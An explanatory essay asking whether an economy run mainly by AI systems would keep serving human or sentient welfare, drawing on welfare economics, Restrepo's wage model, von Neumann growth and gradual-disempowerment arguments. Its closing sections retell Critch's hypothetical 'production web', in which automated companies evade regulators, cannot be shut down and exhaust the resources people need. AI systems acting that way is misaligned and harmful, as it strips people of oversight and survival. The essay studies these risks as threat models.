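# Could a capitalist economy run mainly by AI systems keep human or sentient welfare as its goal?

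## What does it mean to say that an economy has a goal?

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most of the capital and use it to make goods and services for sale at a profit. So far, people have managed its firms, done the work that machines could not do, and bought most of what it produced. In an AI-run economy, AI systems would do most of the work, management and investment, whoever owns the assets. No such economy exists yet, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether it would be good for people, and under what rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies have stayed aligned with human interests only because they could not run without people, and that they may gradually stop needing them.

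A market is an institution in which people or organisations exchange goods and services, usually for money. Capital is what people own and use to produce other things. It includes factories, computers and the money to buy them. Profit is the money a firm has left from its sales after paying its costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) treats private ownership of capital as the defining feature of capitalism, and notes that markets could also exist under other forms of ownership.

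### An order with no purpose of its own

The economist F. A. Hayek thought it a mistake to speak of an economy's goal as people speak of a company's. *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (Hayek 1968) uses two Greek words for two kinds of social order. A *taxis*, such as a household or a firm, is an arrangement that somebody makes for a purpose. A *cosmos* forms from its members' behaviour without anyone designing it, so it has no purpose, although its members can use it for their own purposes. A market is a cosmos, even though each firm in it is a taxis. Nobody knows all the ends that millions of buyers and sellers pursue, so Hayek concluded that nobody can judge the market by how well it serves some agreed ranking of them. On this account, competition achieves the more modest result that firms make whatever they make at the lowest cost anyone knows how to reach.

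Hayek's point implies that an economy has no intentions, but it still makes sense to ask who benefits, because an order that nobody designed can have regular effects. An economy's "goal" can therefore mean the welfare of whichever group its output reliably serves. An economy is aligned if its output reliably serves the welfare of a stated group.

The word "reliably" makes that definition hard to meet. Suppose a region's farmers sell their grain to local families because the families pay the most, and then a fuel company starts to outbid them. If the families still eat, perhaps because a law reserves some of the grain or because they own the land and share in the higher price, the region's economy had their welfare as its goal in this sense. If they go hungry because the grain is made into fuel, the economy did not have that goal, since it fed them only while they were the highest bidders.

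Hayek's analysis gives a reason to worry about AI. In a cosmos, the knowledge and purposes of the individuals who act in it shape the outcome, and Hayek had human individuals in mind. If AI systems replaced humans as workers, managers and buyers, the same kind of order could still form, at costs as low as ever, around purposes other than human ones.

Some writers do ascribe an aim to the economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, describe the present one as having the goal of endless growth, and argue that advanced AI would be far more dangerous there than in an economy that aimed at enough for everyone within environmental limits. Growth in this argument is a target that governments and firms pursue. It leaves open whose lives the extra output improves. A stronger picture is technocapitalism: capitalism seen as one self-reinforcing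 process in which profit funds technology and technology raises profit, an idea close to what the philosopher Nick Land called "technocapital". (The Consilience Project uses "technocapitalism" differently, for the belief that innovation by private companies drives history.)

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*). He was criticizing the trade policy of his time, which he thought sacrificed consumers to producers and treated production as an end in itself.

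### What a perfect market guarantees

Even if production exists for the sake of consumption, prices and output respond directly only to wants backed by money, which economists now call effective demand. In the chapter available as Econlib's *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, Smith distinguished demand in general from the "effectual" demand of people willing to pay what it costs to bring a thing to market. In his example, a very poor man might like a coach and six horses, but no coachbuilder will make him one just because he wants it.

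The strongest theoretical case for markets rests on two theorems about Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that a competitive market is Pareto efficient in equilibrium, when prices make supply match demand for every good.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. Autor, in *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, a set of lecture notes for students at MIT, lists four:

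- Trading costs nothing.
- No buyer or seller has the power to move prices.
- Everyone knows exactly what is on offer.
- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits of a deal that fall on someone who is not party to it and that the price leaves out. Factory smoke is the usual example.

Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, adds the technical condition that there is always some small change each person would prefer to what they have.

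The proof is short for an economy that only exchanges goods. Suppose that sharing out the same goods differently would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they too could have done better with the money they had. Together, the new bundles would then cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, which is impossible because they contain those same goods.

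The argument does not depend on who owned what at the start. Take an economy of two people, Ann and Ben, with 100 units of food and 100 units of firewood between them. Each always spends half of their wealth on each good. Ann begins with all the firewood and 98 units of food, and Ben with the other 2 units of food. Supply matches demand when one unit of food trades for one of firewood, so Ben swaps a unit of food for a unit of firewood. Ann ends up with 99 units of each good and Ben with 1 of each. Even with this unequal split, the market has worked perfectly in the sense that both have gained and no further trade could help one of them without hurting the other.

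Autor takes the example to its limit, where one person owns all the goods and the other owns none. That outcome is already efficient, because no trade is left that both would accept. Hammond describes a dictator who consumes everything except what keeps a group of slaves alive. This can also be Pareto efficient, if freeing the slaves or feeding them better would make the dictator any worse off.

Under the second fundamental theorem, any Pareto efficient outcome can arise from a competitive market if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. If Ann had to give Ben 98 units of firewood before trading began, the two would trade until each had 50 units of each good, which is also an efficient outcome. So efficiency and a fair distribution do not conflict in principle.

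Reaching the fair outcome in practice is harder. The second theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first, including that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes and that firms gain no advantage from size. Hammond also has to exclude cases where a small group owns so much that even receiving everything the others own could not make all its members better off. The transfer must be "lump-sum", meaning that its size does not depend on how much anyone works or trades. Governments rarely know enough to set such transfers.

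A perfect market could thus serve almost anybody, depending on who has something to sell. For most people, that is mainly their labor.

### Welfare, preferences and spending

Both theorems treat people as better off when they get more of what they prefer. Economists call this consumer sovereignty, and Hammond acknowledges that it is an ethical value judgement. Most governments reject it in some cases, for example by suppressing the narcotics trade and making children go to school.

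Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. Spending money or satisfying a preference does not always increase it. Suppose a man with arthritis pays 40 dollars for a supplement that he believes will cure him, and it does nothing. The shop records a 40-dollar sale, and the man has satisfied his preference because he has the bottle he wanted, but his joints hurt as much as before.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) generalise from such cases, arguing that welfare cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences. People sometimes want things for reasons other than their own good, and false beliefs can lead them to want what is worse for them. They still think preferences are useful evidence of welfare, because people's choices reliably indicate what is good for them when they are looking after their own interests and judge those interests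 reasonably well.

Other philosophers tie welfare more closely to preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that a theory based on informed preferences can survive the main objections from economics and philosophy of science. The man with arthritis poses little problem for such a theory, because he would have kept his 40 dollars if he had known the facts. This dispute over what welfare is matters less for interpreting sales figures, because on either view a purchase can fail to make the buyer better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of markets also worry that sellers may satisfy people's wants efficiently only after shifting those wants towards whatever is profitable to supply.

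Spending has its own defect, since it depends on the buyer's budget. Two patients may need and want a drug equally, but if one can offer ten times as much, the seller sees that patient's demand as ten times as strong.

### Human welfare and sentient welfare

A sentient being is one that can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. Humans are sentient, and so are many other animals. People disagree about whether any AI system is or could be sentient. An economy that aims at the welfare of all sentient beings therefore has a different goal from one that aims at the welfare of all humans.

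Human welfare and the welfare of all sentient beings often improve together. A filter on a power station's chimney, for example, gives people and animals downwind cleaner air. But the two conflict in intensive chicken farming, which lowers the price of meat by keeping very large numbers of birds in crowded sheds. The lower price helps households with little money. The sale of a chicken may therefore leave everyone concerned better off if only people count, but it carries a heavy externality once the birds are included.

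*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the first welfare theorem for economies with autonomous AI. It notes that the same outcome may be efficient or inefficient depending on whose welfare counts. The classical theorem counts only human choosers and treats everything else as a tool or a good. The claim that an economy is aligned is therefore incomplete until one specifies whose welfare counts.

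### Five steps by which AI can take over an economy

AI systems can take over five economic roles: work, management, investment, ownership and consumption. The first three are enough to make an economy AI-run, even if people remain the owners and consumers. The roles could pass to AI systems in any order, and each transfer removes a different link between the economy and human interests.

Most people turn their wants into effective demand by spending their wages, which are at risk when AI does the work. Workers also have influence because they can strike or refuse to join an industry they think is harmful, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that such an industry could easily hire competent AI workers instead. AI systems already do some of people's work, such as writing software, drafting documents and answering customers' questions, and the range of work they can do is growing quickly.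 Using results from 2019 to 2025, O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months.

Management is the choice of whom to hire, which suppliers to use and how to run the operation. A human manager can turn down a profitable order because it would harm the neighbours, but an AI manager will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to. Investment determines what the economy will be able to make in ten years, and once AI systems direct it, people lose their say over what firms build next. Firms have begun to delegate both management and investment to AI in narrow forms. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues mentioned automated trading, logistics and product recommendation, but judged that individual humans still guided most economic activity. They expect competition to push delegation further, because a firm that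 insists on strict human oversight will decide more slowly than its rivals.

A firm's owners have a claim on its profits and the final say over what it does. If people keep ownership, they can have an income without working. AI systems have not formally begun to replace people as owners, since the law does not treat them as owners, but some proposals come close. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and humans would own. One objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over society's institutions as AI replaces people in them. The paper's reply, which relies heavily on politics, is that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that humans will still be able to vote and to regulate AI.

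Buyers tell firms what to make through what they buy. So far, AI helps many people choose goods but makes very few of the purchases. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Low trust seems to be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, and 23 per cent trusted it to handle transactions.

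Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, put agents' orders around Black Friday at 197 times those of the 2025 peak season. Agents' share of orders can still be very small after such an increase if it started close to zero. Their average order was 218 dollars, compared with 98 for direct purchases.

These agents spend a person's money on things for that person, so their orders still depend on what a human wants, even if the agent misjudges it. That link disappears when AI-run firms buy chips, electricity and services for their own operations, with no human customer at the end of the supply chain. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all economic activity goes into such operations. Measured output could still grow rapidly, so people couldn't detect the change from growth figures alone.

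## Why do markets serve people now, and what happens when their work is not needed?

Most people get the money they spend by working, and in a competitive market that money determines how much their welfare counts. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960), the economist Takashi Negishi proved that such a market reaches the same outcome as a planner who gives each person a welfare weight. The planner multiplies each person's utility, a measure of how far they get what they prefer, by their weight and makes the total as large as resources and technology allow.

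Each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more dollar would bring them. A dollar usually brings more utility to a poor person than to a rich one, so poor people have lower weights.

This holds because a shopper who spends her money as well as she can gets the same extra utility from her last dollar of bread as from her last dollar of anything else. Suppose that a dollar brings 5 units of utility to a poor shopper and 1 unit to a rich one. Moving a dollar's worth of bread from the rich shopper to the poor one would add 5 units and take away 1, so a planner who counted them equally would make the transfer. If the planner instead gave the poor shopper's utility a weight of one fifth and the rich shopper's a weight of one, the gain and the loss would both be 1, and the transfer would leave the weighted total unchanged. The same is true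 of a small transfer of any other good. Negishi also assumes, roughly, that each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before, so a larger transfer would not raise the total either.

Nobody chooses these weights. They depend on what people own, what they can earn and what things cost, so they shift whenever incomes do.

### A worker with 60 and an owner with 40

The weights are easiest to see if utility is the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. One more dollar then adds utility in inverse proportion to income, and the weight equals income. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe a related result for many goods. Under fairly general conditions, the allocation that maximises a weighted geometric mean of people's utilities is a competitive equilibrium. Maximising that mean is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the logarithms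 of those utilities.

Suppose an economy has one worker, who earns 60 in wages, and one owner, who receives 40 in profits. Their weights are 60 and 40. If firms can make 100 units of goods at a price of 1 each, the weighted total is largest when the worker gets 60 units and the owner gets 40, which is what each can afford. Equal weights would give them 50 each.

Now suppose that AI does the worker's job and the worker owns nothing. All the income goes to the owner, so the worker's weight falls to 0, the owner's rises to 100, and the owner gets all 100 units. The worker needs food as much as before, and the market is still Pareto efficient. Negishi's proof requires everyone to have some income, so the zero is best read as the limit as wages fall. If wages fell to 1, the weights would be 1 and 99.

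The weights also affect what firms develop. At first, a product that made the worker's money go 1 per cent further could earn one and a half times as much as one that did the same for the owner, but it could earn nothing once the worker's wages were gone.

Some economists have built these weights into policy advice. Stanton's *Negishi Welfare Weights* (2010) criticises their use in climate policy models, where they keep the existing distribution of income between world regions fixed. Without them, a model that maximised global welfare would recommend equalising incomes across regions. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), a comment on that article, goes further, arguing that good policy should count everyone's utility equally even if redistribution never happens. Negishi's theorem is compatible with both criticisms, since it describes whose welfare a market in effect maximises and does not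 address whose welfare ought to count.

### Five channels between production and people

Production is now tied to people in at least five ways:

- **Wages:** firms need workers, and their pay gives them a weight in the market.
- **Purchases:** firms earn revenue by making what people choose to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US output.
- **Ownership:** people receive profits, rent and interest, and shareholders can direct firms.
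- **Law:** governments restrict harmful production and tax some people to support others.
- **Refusal:** workers can strike, quit or avoid an industry, and customers can boycott it.

These channels depend on one another. A child or a pensioner can buy food without earning a wage, but the money often comes from a relative's wages, savings from past wages, or taxes on other people's work.

The economic argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from that dependence, with a cup of coffee as its example. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all find it worthwhile to help supply it. She has money to spend mainly because she does useful work for somebody else. The economy provides for her as if it were designed to, but only while other people gain from supplying her and her own work is useful to someone.

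A calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. Unlike earlier machines, AI can increasingly do both, so a worker who loses one task may find that AI can also do the task she would have moved to.

Firms then have several reasons to switch to AI. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing resources, and it works without getting tired. Employers must pay people minimum wages, make social contributions and meet safety standards, while few comparable rules apply to AI. If firms and students think that AI will soon do a job, they invest less in training for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to automate.

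As wages shrink, most households can buy less, unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Strikes and boycotts also lose force, because AI can replace strikers and a boycott costs a firm little if people account for a small part of its sales. People's remaining means of influence are ownership and law, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the law would remain effective, because a state that relies on taxing AI profits needs its citizens less.

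They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. A worker's income might rise from 60 to 90 while the economy grows from 100 to 1,500. With logarithmic utility, the worker's share of the total weight would fall from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could become unaffordable even as entertainment became almost free.

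Rising wages would not rule out the worse outcome. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate one possible path with a simple model in which wages grow early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse, such as the decline in training, but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people organising against it. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) gives this objection some support, reporting that the US midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI buildout.

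The objection is strongest for law, since people can vote without having a job. It is weaker for strikes, which are effective because they stop work. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect organised opponents to face companies with growing wealth to spend on influencing policy and public opinion.

### Why wages could stop following output

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of paid work, given enough computing power, or compute. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. In his model, a finite amount of compute can replace an hour of human work on any task, and harder tasks require more. The model also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

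Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, or else its value will rise without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. It might include crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

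In the long run, AI does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries and compute did everything else. The model fixes the number of people, so deliveries would limit growth, and their price would rise until it was worth using compute for them too. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, because its price never rises that far.

Once compute can do a task at a cost that firms are willing to pay, that cost sets the wage. Suppose that replacing an hour of a logistics planner's work takes 10 units of compute, and that each extra unit of compute adds 3 dollars to output wherever firms use it. Hiring the planner for an hour then saves compute worth 30 dollars. No firm will pay more than that, because compute would be cheaper. If the wage is much lower, firms will compete to hire the planner and push it back up towards 30 dollars.

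If 100 such planners make up the entire workforce, they are equivalent to 1,000 units of compute and together earn 3,000 dollars an hour. The table shows what happens as the supply of compute grows.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $6,000 | $30 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $30,000 | $30 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $300,000 | $30 | 1% |

Output is 50 times as large in the last row as in the first, but the planners earn the same. All the extra income goes to the owners of compute. Supplementary workers whose jobs have not been automated do no better, because firms would replace them if their wages reached the cost of doing so.

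The wage can also fall. If better software cut the compute needed for the planner's work from 10 units to 1, and little else changed, the wage would drop to about 3 dollars unless the planner could move to a task that was still expensive to automate.

The flat wage in the table depends on technology staying fixed. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, which makes workers and compute more productive. The equations imply that wages would rise with technology, but output would rise faster because the supply of compute would also grow, so labor's share would still tend to zero.

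Neither version gives a date. Restrepo equates each person with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ computing operations per second and cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion people would have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. The comparison is crude, since AI may need far less compute than a brain for many tasks and companies have built many data centers since 2023. Still, it shows that labor's share could take a long time to approach zero even if the model is right.

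### Would workers be poorer?

Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages than about their share of income. He shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. This is because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they would leave that zone only if they could earn at least as much outside it.

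This argument leaves out the resources on which Kulveit and colleagues' worst case depends. A zone without AI would still need land for its farms and energy for its machines, and AI-run firms would be bidding for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case. He expects AI to increase the supply of such resources, and adds that even if it did not, the combined total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. But a worker who owns no land could lose while a landowner gained. Whether people as a group do well then depends on who owns what, and the worker's welfare weight could still fall towards zero.

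Even where the wage guarantee holds, it covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose. Automation spreads gradually if compute is scarce, which gives workers time to move between tasks. But if compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as the software is good enough. People in an occupation may then earn unusually high wages until AI can do the last of their tasks, when their pay suddenly falls.

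### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply to fears about automation is the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on how much of other things each gives up to make a given thing.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 10 contracts or design 100 molecules, while a person can write 1 contract or design 1 molecule. The AI system gives up 10 molecules for each contract it writes, while the person gives up only 1. If the person spends an hour on a contract rather than a molecule, the AI system can write one fewer contract and design 10 more molecules. Together they produce the same number of contracts as before and 9 more molecules. So the person still has useful work to do despite being worse at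 both tasks.

The example works because the AI system's time is limited. But a firm can copy an AI system, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A firm that needs another contract can start a second copy and leave the first one designing molecules. What the firm gives up to get the contract, its opportunity cost, is then the cost of running the second copy. If the copy costs 2 dollars an hour to run, a contract costs 20 cents.

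Nobody will then pay a person more than 20 cents for a contract that takes an hour to write. The person still has a comparative advantage in contracts, but nobody can live on 20 cents an hour. If hiring the person and checking the work costs more than 20 cents, there will be no job.

A defender of comparative advantage can answer that AI copies are not free, because chips and electricity are limited and each copy takes compute away from some other use. Restrepo's model includes this limit, which is why wages in it do not fall to zero. But the limit also caps the wage for an hour of a person's work at what the compute needed to replace that hour could earn elsewhere. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that trade with people can be worthwhile at some price, but that price may not support a decent life.

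Restrepo also rejects the idea that comparative advantage would leave some essential work for people. In Ricardo's theory, if one country is far larger than the other, it may produce both goods, and its production costs then determine the two goods' relative prices. An economy with abundant compute is like the large country.

### Work that people want a person to do

The case for human work keeping its value is strongest where customers care who does it. Restrepo thinks people might keep working in hospitality, live performance and entertainment because replacing them could take more compute than it is worth. These jobs could offer people familiar and meaningful work for a long time. He is less sure about therapy. Some patients might value having a human therapist, but he asks whether they would still insist on one if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew each patient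 perfectly and was always available.

In the model, wages in these jobs are still capped because some finite amount of compute can always make up for the missing human. That assumption may be wrong. If an audience would accept only a human pianist, no amount of compute is a substitute, and pianists could raise their prices as their audience grew richer. Human work could then keep a lasting share of income.

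But the audience would need money of its own. If most income went to the owners of compute, performers would earn a good living mainly by pleasing those owners, and people without such skills would gain little. A pianist's welfare would have substantial weight in this economy, while an unemployed logistics planner's might have almost none.

### Labor's share in 2026

Labor's share of income has already fallen in the United States, though AI is unlikely to be the main cause so far. Reuters reports that the share held roughly steady between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, then reached a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues, using a different data series, described it as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. The newer figures suggest the tie between production and wages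 was already weaker than their description implied.

The timing suggests that AI is not the main cause of the fall in workers' share of income. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000, and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Most of the fall therefore came before AI could do much office work. Economists disagree about the causes. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income.

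A narrower measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) notes that a lower share need not mean lower pay, because profits may be growing faster than wages. Relative disempowerment would produce the same pattern, but so would a long decline in workers' bargaining power.

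Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. According to Reuters, he also saw evidence that AI was raising demand and adding jobs. But he saw signs that it may already be replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

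## Could AI companies end up producing only for one another?

Automated factories need customers, but those customers can be other firms, as they mostly are for steelworks today. The need for customers therefore does not guarantee people lasting influence over the economy. A closed production loop is a group of firms that supply all of one another's inputs and need no human workers or customers.

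### A battery company without people

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined an economy of this kind in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He called the post speculative and said Nick Land had inspired it. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. Eventually, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something beyond that.

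Alexander then removes these people one by one. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so a company run only for its shareholders' returns might well make all of them. Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders. Finally, the mother disappears too, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials.

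If the same thing happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies that made goods for other algorithm-run companies. The companies could go on building mines, railways and factories. Alexander called this an "ascended economy" and thought it would be vast, efficient and pointless.

The last two steps are the most harmful, because until then the shareholders still receive the profits and the mother can still buy her car.

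### Ten robots that build twelve

Alexander's simplest loop has only two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Suppose that 10 robots produce 120 tonnes of steel before they wear out, and that each new robot takes 10 tonnes. That is enough steel for 12 new robots, so the number of robots grows by 20 per cent without a human customer. At that rate, there would be about 91,000 robots after 50 generations.

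Now suppose that people take some of the steel for their own use. The table shows how quickly this slows the loop down.

| Steel people take from every 120 tonnes | Robots built with the rest | Growth per period | Robots after 50 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20% | About 91,000 |
| 10 tonnes | 11 | 10% | About 1,170 |
| 20 tonnes | 10 | 0% | 10 |

### Why growth is fastest when people consume least

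The mathematician John von Neumann analysed the general case in a paper he first presented in 1932. Its English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), describes an economy with any number of goods and production processes. Each process turns some goods into others in fixed proportions, so doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. As with steel and robots, the goods are made from one another. Von Neumann assumed that labor and natural resources could expand without limit, that workers consume only the necessities of life, and that all other income is reinvested.

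He asked how fast such an economy could grow while keeping its proportions the same. Call the growth factor α, so that α is 1.2 for growth of 20 per cent. To keep growing at that rate, the economy must satisfy one condition for every good:

α × (amount used as input) ≤ (amount produced)

The good with the lowest ratio of output to input limits how fast the economy can grow. Growth is fastest with the mix of processes that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible.

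Von Neumann proved that such a mix always exists, that competitive prices support it, and that the interest factor (one plus the interest rate) then equals α. In the steel loop, 10 robots cost as much as 100 tonnes of steel and produce 120 tonnes, so the return on investment is 20 per cent, the same as the growth rate.

People can consume only the part of this period's output that isn't used as input for the next. De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi (2012), in *Von Neumann's growth model*, express this as an equation in which faster growth requires putting more of the output back into production. They also review results for large networks of randomly chosen production processes. When there are many more processes than goods, almost every good in the fastest-growing economies goes entirely back into production, leaving little to consume.

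People appear in this model as a cost of production. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, note that the model leaves out consumers' preferences. They place it in the tradition of classical economists such as Ricardo, who treated workers' necessities as inputs, like raw materials and tools.

Competition between production methods can make an input unnecessary. Suppose an older way of producing 120 tonnes of steel uses 8 robots and workers whose food costs as much as 3 robots. It turns inputs worth 11 robots into steel worth 12, a return of about 9 per cent. This method can keep going until an all-robot method offers 20 per cent. Inputs worth 11 robots must then produce steel worth at least 13.2, so the older method makes a loss and shuts down. No remaining process needs the workers' food, even though nobody decided to stop feeding them.

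The model shows which economy grows fastest, but the owners of a real economy may want something other than growth. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* describes a 1960 version by the economist Michio Morishima in which workers spend their wages and capitalists spend part of their profits on goods they want. If the owners of the steel loop spent half their profits, the loop would grow by 10 per cent per period, as in the middle row of the table.

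An economy that builds little except mines and factories may also still serve people's welfare, because consuming less now can let them consume more later. Results called turnpike theorems show that even a planner who cares about people's consumption should, over a long enough period, keep the economy close to its path of fastest growth most of the time. If the owners of the steel loop took nothing for 50 periods and then stopped expanding, they could take about 182,000 tonnes of steel every period from then on, compared with 20 tonnes if they had stopped expanding at the start.

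The assumption about natural resources is the least realistic one. As Kurz and Salvadori explain, the classical economists thought things nobody can produce, above all land, limited growth. Ricardo wrote in a letter that profits would never fall if every addition to capital came with a new piece of fertile land. The companies in a real loop would eventually run short of land, ore and energy and bid against people for them, as in Kulveit and colleagues' worst case.

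### Would anyone build a closed loop?

Alexander doubted that anyone would deliberately create a loop of companies that sell only to one another. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, so each one should exist to meet some human want, however indirectly. A rich person could pay to set up a loop of steel and robot companies but would have no reason to. He applied the same reasoning to ownership. If one company owns another, which owns a third, the chain should end with the original human investors. That would make humans the "stockholders of last resort", though he added, "is this right?"

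The argument about customers explains why companies are founded, but a company can later change whom it serves. A steel firm founded to supply carmakers could lose them as drivers became poorer, and survive by selling steel for mining robots. Investors don't have to want steel or robots to put money into a loop, since a 20 per cent return is reason enough. The argument about ownership is stronger, because people who own a loop can take out their returns and spend them. The loop would then serve its owners, even without any human customers.

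Alexander thought the economy could still stop serving people by accident. Two pricing algorithms had once responded to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than 20 million dollars, but he worried more about small errors adding up. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mining firm from the people at the end of the chain, and the companies in each layer want something slightly different from what the next layer needs. The mining firm's work might then be of no use to anybody. If each layer kept 99 per cent of the value to people, 37 per cent would remain after a hundred layers, and if each kept 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would remain.

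That calculation assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected. In practice, a firm that sends out the wrong parts soon loses its customers, which limits the error at each step. But customers correct only what matters to them, and a whole chain can pursue something of doubtful value. Alexander's example was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. He could not say whose needs this would serve, or how much of an economy could consist of such projects.

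People could also create non-human customers deliberately. A philanthropist might set up an automated charity that paid for mathematical research forever. Alexander expected such buyers to have little influence, since they could steer the economy only in proportion to their money. (AI systems with interests of their own would be buyers of a different kind.)

He did not predict an ascended economy. He expected superintelligent AI to arrive too suddenly for such an economy to develop beforehand. Since then, AI has spread through ordinary businesses, which has made a gradual version easier to imagine.

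### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch credits Alexander with the idea of an ascended economy and describes how one could grow out of ordinary business decisions. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and organisations share power, with none in control.

His main story begins with software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that use it negotiate and deliver faster, so their competitors have to adopt it or fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who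 leave with generous retirement packages.

People do well at first because the web of companies sells them large amounts of very cheap goods. These benefits also make legal action difficult, since antitrust law focuses mainly on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the payment records they might have used to see what was going on. Even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy.

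By the time people are sure that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they already depend on the web for basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies, which no longer have to please anyone, gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody can survive.

Critch then changes the details, but the story ends the same way each time. In one variant, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax their own rules or lose influence.

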